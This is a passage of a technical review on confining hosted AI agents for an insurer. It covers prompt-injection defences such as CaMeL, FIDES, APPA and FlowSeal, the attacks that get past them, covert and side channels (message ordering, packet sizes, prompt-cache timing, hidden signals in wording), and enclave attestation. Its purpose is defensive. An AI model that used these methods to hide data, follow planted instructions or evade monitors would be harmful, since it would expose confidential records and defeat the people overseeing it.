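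*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent keeps to a plan derived from trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. The guarantee therefore restricts the agent only as much as the plan does. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the model wrote a plan for this task with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which branches ran.

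Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. One is that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the assignment that depends on the secret runs. In their example, a plan sets a public variable to true, then changes it to false unless a bank balance is high. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so the variable stays true and public, and the plan can send an email because of it, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that it doesn't track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

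Labels can also disappear when agents hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. One agent read and summarized job applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Their remedy sends untrusted values through a separate data channel. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel.

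CaMeL has no proof of secrecy. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem does not rule out leaks of information through whether a program finishes, and it holds only if the developer labels the data sources correctly and puts checks on every sensitive tool. If a plan contains no endorsements, the policy holds even when the model that wrote the plan is fully compromised, as an insurer should assume of any model it cannot inspect.

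Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, with its checks always on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the contents in advance, and no label could show that the new instructions were false.

### FIDES hides text behind variables

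CaMeL's plan cannot change in response to unexpected content in a document. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next step after each tool call. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES substitutes the contents and checks their label.

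The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy might let it influence a payment but block a sentence from the same document from doing so. If the planning model instead opens the variable that holds the text, the planning model's context takes on the variable's label.

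Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

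The basic agent shows the effect of a label that can only become more restrictive, and FIDES recovers part of the loss in every group except travel. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either agent with checks.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in advance. An insurer has to decide which fields are open to tampering before seeing any attacks. The attacks are also dated. Kravchenko and colleagues ran 160 AgentDojo office episodes on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, with no defence, and the model never complied with an attack.

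Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. They considered full noninterference too restrictive for a useful agent. FIDES stops the agent from copying secret data to a place where an unauthorised person can read it, but someone could still learn a secret by watching which tools the agent calls. If the agent asks for extra documents only in cancer cases, the request reveals the diagnosis even when its text doesn't. The proof treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing and message length.

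A person can approve a step that was refused, so the task can continue. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons of task completion overlook how often agents need such approval. An unprotected agent needs it for every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs it only when a check fails. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

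Prudentia can also request an endorsement of a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. For the insurer, an assessor could read an invoice once before the agent acts on it. This saves time only if the assessor reads the invoice properly, and even a careful reader would miss white text on a white page unless the software makes it visible.

### APPA looks for a way around a refusal

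Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to check a tool call twice. Before the call, it works out what label the context would have afterwards. If it checked only the current label, it would allow a call to a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. After the call, APPA checks what the tool returned before the model sees it.

When APPA refuses a call, it lists what the agent may do instead. The agent might complete a missing step, get approval for that exact call, or have a trusted program remove the sensitive part. It can also open the document in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy takes on the stricter label and returns only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a whole number or a choice from a list. APPA then discards the copy. The format limits how much information a malicious document can pass back, but a returned value may still be false,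 and the insurer decides whether to treat it as trusted.

The main test, Bench-Corp, consists of 20 office scenarios that the researchers designed around these mechanisms. APPA completed 88%, 89.5% and 90% of runs with three models, each tested in 200 runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. Comparable agents with enforcement relaxed completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 35% when the researchers removed the suggested ways forward and to 56.5% when they removed the temporary copies.

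On AgentThreatBench, which other researchers wrote, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of runs, again with no successful attack. It scored higher than FIDES in most of these comparisons. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison is little evidence of how FIDES would perform with well-written policies.

Kravchenko and colleagues treat the model as untrusted in their proofs, which suits the insurer. Even if an attacker controls the model, a call that fails a release rule is blocked unless someone with the registered authority to grant that exception approves it. This guarantee holds only if the tool descriptions are accurate and the checking code and any program that changes labels are correct. The paper says that this is not general noninterference.

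### FlowSeal and requests that don't look like requests

An attacker may be able to extract confidential data through requests that look like ordinary work, without planting instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests. In one, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about a patient and asks the agent to delete whatever doesn't match its records. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the attacker can see which facts remain, and those are the true ones. Against an agent with detailed privacy instructions in its prompt, this attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items.

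The FlowSeal defence puts a program between the agent and its tools. Each sensitive record carries its owner's name, and FlowSeal tracks which ones the agent has read. When the agent writes to someone without permission to see those records, a separate language model compares the text with the records and outputs "safe" or "blocked". The agent cannot skip this check, because FlowSeal triggers it on every outgoing call.

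FlowSeal cut the leak in the deletion attack to 2.3%. In an attack that asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, 0.5% of items leaked, compared with 28.4% when the researchers removed the program in front of the tools. With FlowSeal, completion of harmless tasks fell from 81.2% to 72.4%. In tests where the patient was willing to consent, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the records it should have, while the prompt-based defences shared 61% to 86%.

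Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the checking model makes a mistake. That exception is large, because such mistakes caused most of the remaining leaks in their tests. They also exclude prompt injection, so the insurer would need another defence against Ana's invoice.

The checking model receives the full text of every relevant record. In the tests, it ran on a commercial cloud service. If the insurer also ran it there, each leak check would send the diagnoses to a vendor, so this model too has to run on the insurer's machines.

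### Where the enforcing code runs

In FIDES, ordinary code compares the labels and stops calls that fail the check, as Costa and colleagues' published algorithm shows. Shim and colleagues are wrong to write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. But the code runs inside the agent loop, and in some hosted products the vendor runs that loop.

An insurer that uses a plain API runs its own loop and can adopt any of these mechanisms. With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, the insurer controls only the tools. It can put a gateway in front of them, a program that reads every call and result. Kravchenko and colleagues state that APPA's checks before and after a tool call fit there, but its temporary conversations need control of the model's context. Whether the other mechanisms fit also depends on whether they need that control.

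| Mechanism | Insurer runs the loop | Vendor runs the loop, insurer runs the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Check the recipient before a tool sends data | Yes | Yes |
| FlowSeal's check of outgoing text | Yes | Yes, with a local checking model |
| Keep data from the vendor | Check every prompt | Check every tool result |
| Replace a tool result with a variable name | Yes | Yes, if the gateway does it |
| Track how far to trust the context | Yes | Only if the gateway sees every source |
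| Write the plan before reading any data | Yes | No |
| Read a document in a temporary conversation | Yes | No |

The gateway can enforce secrecy fairly well. The insurer's files reach the vendor's loop only as tool results, so the gateway can block any result the vendor isn't allowed to read. It can also keep a list of the results it has returned and block messages to anyone who isn't allowed to read everything on the list. If the agent keeps notes at the vendor, the gateway has to carry the list over to later sessions, because a diagnosis from Monday's session could reappear in Tuesday's.

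Integrity is harder to enforce from the gateway. A web search that runs on the vendor's servers can bring a stranger's text into the context without passing through the gateway, and the vendor's loop may also add its own instructions. Because the gateway never receives the whole context, it is safest to treat the context as untrusted from the start. A rule that payments need a trusted context would then block every payment. The remaining protection is a limit on what each action can do, which the insurer's guard already provides.

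The gateway also cannot determine where an argument came from unless the model passes a variable name that the gateway issued. If the model writes an email address, the address may come from the insurer's instructions or from the invoice. In CaMeL, the interpreter can identify the source because it computed the value.

Anthropic's private beta of November 2026 moves the loop to the customer, which should make the other mechanisms possible. To use them, the insurer would have to change the vendor's harness or put its own program between the harness and the model. That program could check every prompt and start a separate conversation for each document.

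For invoices, the insurer could avoid most of this. The plan for Ana's claim doesn't depend on anything in her invoice, so the same plan can serve every claim of that kind. The hosted model can write it once, and a programmer can review it before use. The insurer could also check it automatically with Nikolaou and colleagues' software, which tests a plan against rules for the whole run, such as "no approval before the amounts match". After that, the vendor has no part in checking invoices and cannot change the plan from one claim to the next.

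## Covert channels and how to bound them

Guards and labels control what a message contains, but information can also travel in things that nobody labelled, such as the order in which the insurer sends its claims or when it sends each one. A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. Lampson's file locks were an early example. Researchers usually call a leak a side channel if it has no deliberate sender, as when an eavesdropper guesses a topic from the size of encrypted packets.

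### Storage channels and timing channels

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for secure computers, divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource such as the processor, and another detects the effect on its own response time.

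*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a storage channel in Unix, which refuses to delete a directory that contains files. A program that handles secrets can put a file in a directory to signal 1, or leave it empty to signal 0. An uncleared program then reads the bit by trying to delete the directory. Millen (1987) had already pointed out that error messages denying access are a source of information.

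Gligor sees no fundamental difference between storage and timing channels and separates them only for consistency with the Orange Book. In either case, the sender and receiver have to agree on when a bit is ready. If they signal this through a shared file, the channel is a storage channel. If they both watch a clock instead, the same leak is a timing channel. The label mattered in practice because the Orange Book required developers seeking its B2 rating to search only for storage channels, and required a search for timing channels starting at the next rating up.

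Prompt caching in hosted models creates a channel that fits both definitions. Many vendors cache their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. A customer can detect the reuse because the answer starts sooner, or because the vendor's reply includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. An insurer that searched for only one type of channel could miss one of these signs.

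### Finding channels with a shared-resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's shared-resource matrix, published in 1983, is a systematic way to search. Gligor describes the steps:

1. List every operation that a program can ask the system to perform.
2. Draw a table of these operations against the attributes of everything they share, and mark whether each operation reads or modifies each attribute.
3. Add indirect reads. If one attribute affects another, whoever reads the second also learns about the first.
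4. Look for attributes that one party can modify and another can read, although the policy forbids information to flow between them.
5. For each of these, work out a realistic way to use it. Some potential channels turn out to have none.

A condensed version for the insurer might look like this:

| Shared attribute | Who can change it | Who can read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three codes | Message builder | Vendor | Authorised |
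| Random reference number | Guard | Vendor | Nothing useful |
| Order of the claims | Message builder | Vendor | Potential channel |
| Time of sending | Message builder | Vendor, network observers | Potential channel |
| Length and timing of the reply | Vendor's model | Network observers | Potential channel |
| Prompt cache | Customers who share it | Customers who share it | Potential channel |

The third step finds leaks that are easy to overlook. For example, if the insurer's software holds a claim back while it checks the diagnosis, when the claim is sent depends on the diagnosis, so the vendor can infer the diagnosis from when the claim arrives.

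The reference number is harmless only because the guard draws it at random. Many operating systems used to number their processes in sequence, so one program could tell whether another had started a process since it last checked. Gligor puts this channel's capacity at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and says that random numbering can make it negligible with almost no downside.

The matrix treats an authorised path as harmless, which makes sense when the receiver is allowed to see everything the sender knows. Here the vendor is allowed to see the codes but not the diagnosis, and malicious software could use false codes to send the diagnosis. The insurer therefore also has to calculate how much information the authorised path can carry.

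The matrix is also only as complete as the description of the system. Gligor compared a matrix built from the reference manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code for a secure version of Xenix. For one shared variable, the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations. The insurer has the source code for its own side of the boundary but only documentation for the vendor's, so it should expect to miss channels on the vendor's side.

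Few organisations have to do covert channel analysis. The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes it, along with an estimate of each channel's maximum rate. But according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a copy of the catalogue entry, no standard baseline includes it, not even the one for high-impact systems.

### How much leakage the Orange Book accepted

The Orange Book gives rough limits for covert channels. It classes a rate above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a system that can leak data that fast should not be called secure. It considers a maximum rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most applications, since slow channels are built into any shared computer and removing them can be very expensive. It also recommends that systems be able to log the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second,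 so administrators can find and deal with serious leaks.

Gligor's guide adds rules for measuring a channel against such limits. Interference from other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but the analyst has to assume that only the sender and receiver are running, because the attacker may choose a time when no other programs are running.

The guide also gives a method, due to Millen, for signals that take different amounts of time. Suppose a 0 takes one millisecond and a 1 takes two, as in the leak that the Pump was built to slow down. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t milliseconds. Each starts with a 0, leaving t − 1 milliseconds, or with a 1, leaving t − 2, so

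N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

For large t, this number grows by a factor of about 1.618 every millisecond. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per millisecond, or 694 bits per second, which matches Kang and Moskowitz's formula.

### The most that a permitted message can carry

If every message must come from a fixed list of k values, one message can carry at most log₂ k bits, because with more than k possible secrets, at least two would have to share a message. A series of n messages has at most kⁿ versions, so it can carry at most n log₂ k bits.

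Information theory gives the same limit for senders that choose at random. Let S be the secret, M the message, and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information that M gives about S is

I(S; M) = H(M) − H(M | S) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ k.

The limit holds whatever code the sender and receiver have agreed on, and however clever they are.

For the insurer's 32 claim types, 16 amount bands and 8 regions, the limit is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 bits. A free-text reason of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,322 bits. For 5,000 claims a day, the limits are:

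| What crosses the boundary | Bits per claim | Bits per day | Average bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three codes, outbound | 12 | 60,000 | 0.69 |
| One of four decisions, inbound | 2 | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| Decision plus one of 60 standard reasons | 7.9 | 39,500 | 0.46 |
| Decision plus document type and deadline | 9.1 | 45,700 | 0.53 |
| Free-text reason, inbound | 3,322 | 16.6 million | 192 |

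The outbound figure limits everything the vendor can learn from the sequence of codes, including what the insurer intends to share. If malicious software controls the message builder, it could use all 60,000 bits to encode diagnoses.

The inbound figure is the most data that someone at the vendor can send to malicious software inside the insurer's network. In a similar example from Gligor, an outsider uses a covert channel to send instructions to code hidden in an accounts-payable program, which then prints cheques for people who should not get them. A day's decisions could carry 1,250 bytes of such instructions, while a day's free-text reasons could carry about two megabytes, enough for a sizeable program.

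These figures are ceilings and give little indication of how much actually leaks. Real claims are unevenly distributed across the codes, so even honest codes carry less than 12 bits each, and most English sentences carry only a small fraction of the information that 200 arbitrary tokens could. Estimating the actual leak would require guesses about the attacker, but the insurer can calculate the ceiling from its own message format without knowing anything about the model.

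The ceiling is correct only if k counts everything the receiver can tell apart. If the message builder can send a claim at any second within a minute, and the vendor records the time, the 60 possible sending times add log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, to each claim's original 12. Sending no message is one more possibility to count.

Under the Orange Book's limits, the outbound codes would pass as a slow channel and the free-text reasons would be a fast one. But those limits were meant for systems full of classified files, where an attacker would want to copy a lot of data. When the secret is small, a few bits can be enough. A 128-bit encryption key fits in the codes of 11 claims, and the insurer sends that many claims in about three minutes. If one in 50 claimants has cancer, identifying which of the day's 5,000 claimants have it takes about 707 bits, which fit in the codes of 59 claims.

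The insurer can reduce the hidden part of the outbound flow without lowering the ceiling. A second program on a separate machine can recompute the codes from each record and block any that differ. Malicious software in the message builder could then no longer hide data in false codes, but it could still hide data in the order of the claims. If the claims were spread evenly across the combinations, their order could carry about 50,000 bits a day. If the claims are sent in overnight batches, the guard can close this channel by sorting them by code first. Sorting doesn't make the model less useful, because it processes each claim separately.

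### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone on the network between the insurer and the vendor sees only encrypted packets. The usual encryption for web traffic hides the text but adds a fixed amount to its length, so an observer can still work out how long each piece of text was. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the sizes and timing of the packets depend on the words of the answer.

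In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise the topic of an encrypted conversation from packet sizes and times. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers on the packet data. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

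The classifiers were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%. Packet sizes alone were enough for most of the strong results.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could catch a fifth of the conversations about the target topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about that topic. This projection is much weaker evidence than the test, because even a classifier with no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, more than nine in ten of the conversations it flagged would be unrelated to the topic. The test also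 covered only one topic.

After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other vendors declined or never answered. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains that OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply. Mistral's fix works in a similar way.

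In a test on one model that Microsoft hosts, this padding reduced average precision on a balanced test set only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless does not consider the remaining risk a practical one. That is more plausible than these scores suggest, because average precision on a balanced test is a poor measure of how well an observer can detect rare topics. The same model scored 93.4% without padding in the main experiment, but if an observer wanted to catch a tenth of the target conversations, only a projected 2.3% of the conversations they flagged would be on the target topic.

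Other attacks exploit different parts of the stream. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study of speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text arrives in larger bursts, which let an observer identify a user's prompt from a set of 50 with over 75% accuracy at a low randomness setting.

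*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to teams of agents. The researchers' classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with about 86% accuracy, or 67% to 78% from a single agent's traffic. With ordinary prompts, it identified the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time from the response traffic alone, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers ran small open models on their own server, so their results may overstate what an observer can learn from commercial services that pad their replies.

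The insurer is less exposed than a chatbot user, since anyone watching already knows that it handles claims. But an unpadded reply could reveal the decision itself. "Approve" has 7 letters and "request documents" has 16 and a space, so the encrypted replies would differ in length even without streaming. Replacing the decisions with the letters A to D removes that difference. If the model reasons for longer about difficult claims, the delay may still reveal information, unless the insurer waits for a whole batch to finish.

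### Other customers and the prompt cache

An attacker who is also a customer can use a shared cache to discover other customers' prompts without watching the network. The attacker sends the vendor a guess at how someone's prompt begins. If the answer starts unusually fast, somebody has probably sent a prompt with that beginning recently.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 vendors in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the second prompt's time to first token with that of a completely new prompt, using 250 measurements of each. They reported caching only when chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tests.

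Gu and colleagues found prompt caching at eight vendors, seven of which shared some caches among all customers. At most vendors, an attacker could detect a cached prompt from the response time with an average precision of around 0.8. After they told the vendors, at least five made changes, such as separating customers' caches or updating their documentation.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) retested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected to them directly. Sharing occurred when customers went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many vendors under its own account. For Groq, every reply that gave a cache count showed that one customer's prompt had benefited from another's. For OpenAI, 4.8% of requests showed this. The sharing stopped when customers used their own vendor keys through OpenRouter, because the vendor could then tell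 them apart.

Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct another user's prompt one token at a time, but could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Fahey writes as if they had shown how to do it. Each probe also puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoils later measurements. The attack therefore works best for confirming a guess about a long text.

The insurer's prompts are a poor target because they differ only in three codes at the end, and with 5,000 claims a day, many of the 4,096 possible combinations would be in use anyway. A competitor could at most confirm a guess at the insurer's fixed instructions. A customer that pastes long standard contracts into its prompts has more to lose.

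Giving each customer a separate cache removes this leak and loses few cache hits, because different customers' prompts rarely share long beginnings. A vendor could also delay every cached answer so that it takes as long as a new one. The vendor would still save computing time, but customers would lose the faster response.

### Information hidden in ordinary text

A language model can send a hidden signal by choosing between equally natural ways to express the same point. Choosing between two wordings carries one bit, and a long text offers many such choices. A reader who doesn't know the code would see an ordinary paragraph. Nobody can rule out a signal by reading the text, because each wording is natural on its own.

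A model can also leak information this way without trying to. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and told it to keep the PIN secret. They then asked it for lists of ten random even numbers and discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit.

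The PIN still slightly changed the probability of each number. The researchers had the model's weights, so they could insert each candidate PIN into the instructions and calculate how likely the model was to produce the observed lists. From about 20 lists, they correctly identified 24 of 50 PINs, each with 10,000 possible values. In a simpler test, telling the model that someone would audit it for leaks reduced the effect but did not remove it.

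This experiment also shows that an actual leak can be far below the ceiling. Ten random even numbers below 10,000 can carry about 120 bits, so 20 lists can carry about 2,400. A PIN has only 13.3 bits, so the accidental leak used less than 1% of the capacity. Software designed to use the channel could probably send far more.

The vendor of a hosted model already sees everything in the prompt, so it doesn't need this attack. The attack matters if the insurer runs an open model on full claim files and sends the resulting text elsewhere. The attacker can download an open model's weights but also needs to know roughly what the instructions looked like. The attack did no better than chance when the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, because the model gave nearly the same list every time. An insurer that releases only one of four possible decisions for each claim similarly limits any leak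 to two bits per claim.

### What each countermeasure costs

Fixed formats are the insurer's most efficient measure. The 60 standard reasons cut the inbound ceiling by a factor of about 420, though staff must spend time on claims that fit none of them.

Padding adds little overhead for short messages. Bringing every overnight batch up to 6,000 with dummy claims means 20% more requests on a typical day. Padding a streamed conversation adds more overhead and protects less. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding fake packets, which doubled or tripled the traffic but only reduced the attack's score against one OpenAI model from 98.1% to 93.3%. Sending five tokens at a time worked well for most models they tested, but the attack still scored 94.8% against the same OpenAI model. The customer can avoid the stream's timing pattern by waiting for the complete answer, and the delay only matters if a person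 is watching the screen.

Random delays slow a timing channel without closing it, because an attacker can repeat a signal and average out the noise. Gligor reports that blurring the clocks on one secure system reduced its performance by 5% to 6%. Delays affect honest users less when they apply only to events that those users rarely cause. For example, if the insurer's guard reports refused payments to the model, it could report at most one refusal an hour. An attacker who needed nine proposals to find the exact sum claimed would need most of a working day, while an honest model would seldom be delayed.

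Limiting the number of messages lowers the ceiling proportionally, but it also reduces the number of claims the model can triage. If the insurer halves the outbound ceiling this way, 2,500 claims a day go to staff instead. Limits suit agents better, since an agent often requests more than it needs. If an agent receives 40 tool results of 500 tokens each during a task, cutting each result to 50 tokens lowers the ceiling from about 332,000 bits to 33,200. That is still more than 4,000 bytes, which could easily include a claimant's diagnosis and bank account number.

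An insurer that runs the model itself can also add random noise to the model's choice of words. In a small test, Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise to the probabilities of number tokens and recovered one of six PINs, down from four without it. The model's error in predicting ordinary text rose by 6%. With more noise, they recovered none, and the error rose by 24%. Six PINs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the noise would have to cover far more than numbers to protect a free-text reason.

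The insurer can paraphrase text it receives from the vendor by having a model on its own machines reword each reason. This destroys most signals that depend on exact wording, but not signals in the choice or order of facts, and it can introduce mistakes into a reason that an assessor will rely on. It also sets no useful limit on how much information gets through, because the rewritten text can still be almost anything. If the local model instead picks the closest of the 60 standard reasons, the vendor's text can pass on at most 5.9 bits per reason.

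## Enclaves and attestation on the vendor's hardware

Fixed formats and padding limit how much information reaches the vendor, but the vendor can read whatever arrives. An enclave is meant to prevent this by keeping the vendor out of the memory the model uses. Where this works, a caller can confine a hosted model. The model also runs much faster than under homomorphic encryption because the chip computes on unencrypted data.

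Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. The protected area can include Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, so language models can run there too. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) reports that Microsoft has a model service of this kind and that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar ones.

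### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how someone outside the data centre can check an enclave before trusting it with data. For the insurer, the procedure would go like this:

1. At the factory, the chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
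2. When the vendor starts the enclave, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave puts in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything that goes to disk.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These hashes are called measurements.
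4. The enclave creates its own pair of keys for receiving data.
5. The insurer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip returns a signed report with the measurements, the enclave's public key and the nonce. This report is the attestation.
6. The insurer checks the signature, the nonce and every measurement.
7. If they all match what it expects, the insurer sets up an encrypted connection with the enclave's public key and sends the claim. Otherwise it sends nothing.

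The nonce stops the vendor from replaying a report saved before it changed the software. The report includes the enclave's public key so that the vendor can't show the insurer a report from an enclave running the expected software and then receive the claim on a different machine.

The insurer also needs to know which program the measurements correspond to. A hash by itself shows only that the enclave runs some fixed program. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file, and so the same hash. The insurer can do this itself or rely on others, because one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a vendor that runs something else.

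Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, the chip's microcode and security firmware, because their source is secret. The insurer has to trust the chipmaker for these layers, as it already does for the signature. The attestation report includes their version numbers, so the insurer can refuse a chip with outdated firmware. Trask and colleagues add that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for an operator to use them against one victim.

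### What a matching report leaves open

Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may still be harmful. Suppose the vendor publishes the source code of its model server, and one line copies every prompt to the vendor's log. The insurer can rebuild the program and confirm that its hash matches the attested one, but the vendor can still read the insurance claims in the log.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its protection doesn't cover, including a malicious system image from the model's provider, flawed model-serving code, an application that logs what it receives, side channels and physical attacks. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

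The measurements describe the software as it loaded. If the system allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the insurer checks the report. Trask and colleagues therefore use an operating system with logins, keyboard and screen disabled, and remove or restrict the application's ability to send messages. They also suggest that if a model tampered with its own sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which takes the hashes at loading. Detecting the tampering would require continuing to measure the software as it runs.

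Attestation may also not identify the model, because a vendor usually loads the weights as data after the software has started. Unless the measured program hashes the weights and reports the result, the insurer learns which code ran but not which model. Statistical tests of the model's answers are another way to check which model ran.

### Two parties that hide things from each other

The outside tester wants to keep its 500 questions from the vendor, and the vendor wants to keep its weights from the tester. An enclave can keep both private if both parties check the attestation report and agree on the program inside.

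Trask and colleagues compare this to two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. They start an enclave whose published program accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the attestation before entering a balance.

The millionaires can read the whole program, but a vendor may consider its model-serving code a trade secret, and a tester may consider its scoring method one too. Trask and colleagues' solution uses the fact that even secret code consists of small, public operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. A party may hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an allow-list, none of which can send data anywhere. A program called syft-restrict checks this, and the enclave certifies the result, so the other party can approve code it cannot fully read.

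PySyft, an open-source program from OpenMined, manages the exchange. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. In the design, that party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege. Each side can first upload a mock model or mock questions so the other can write compatible code. Both then upload the real material and review each other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve, and the parties decide in advance who receives the result.

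### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilots

OpenMined first tried running an evaluation inside an enclave in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code but not its dataset. Both the model and the dataset were already public, so the trial put no confidential model or data at risk.

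On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations with real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. One was with AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, and used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The other was with Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI). Trask and colleagues' paper is the technical report on both evaluations.

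| | 2024 trial | AVERI pilot | Singapore AISI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Model provided by | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL, a biology dataset | Reserve prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark | Prompts to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context |
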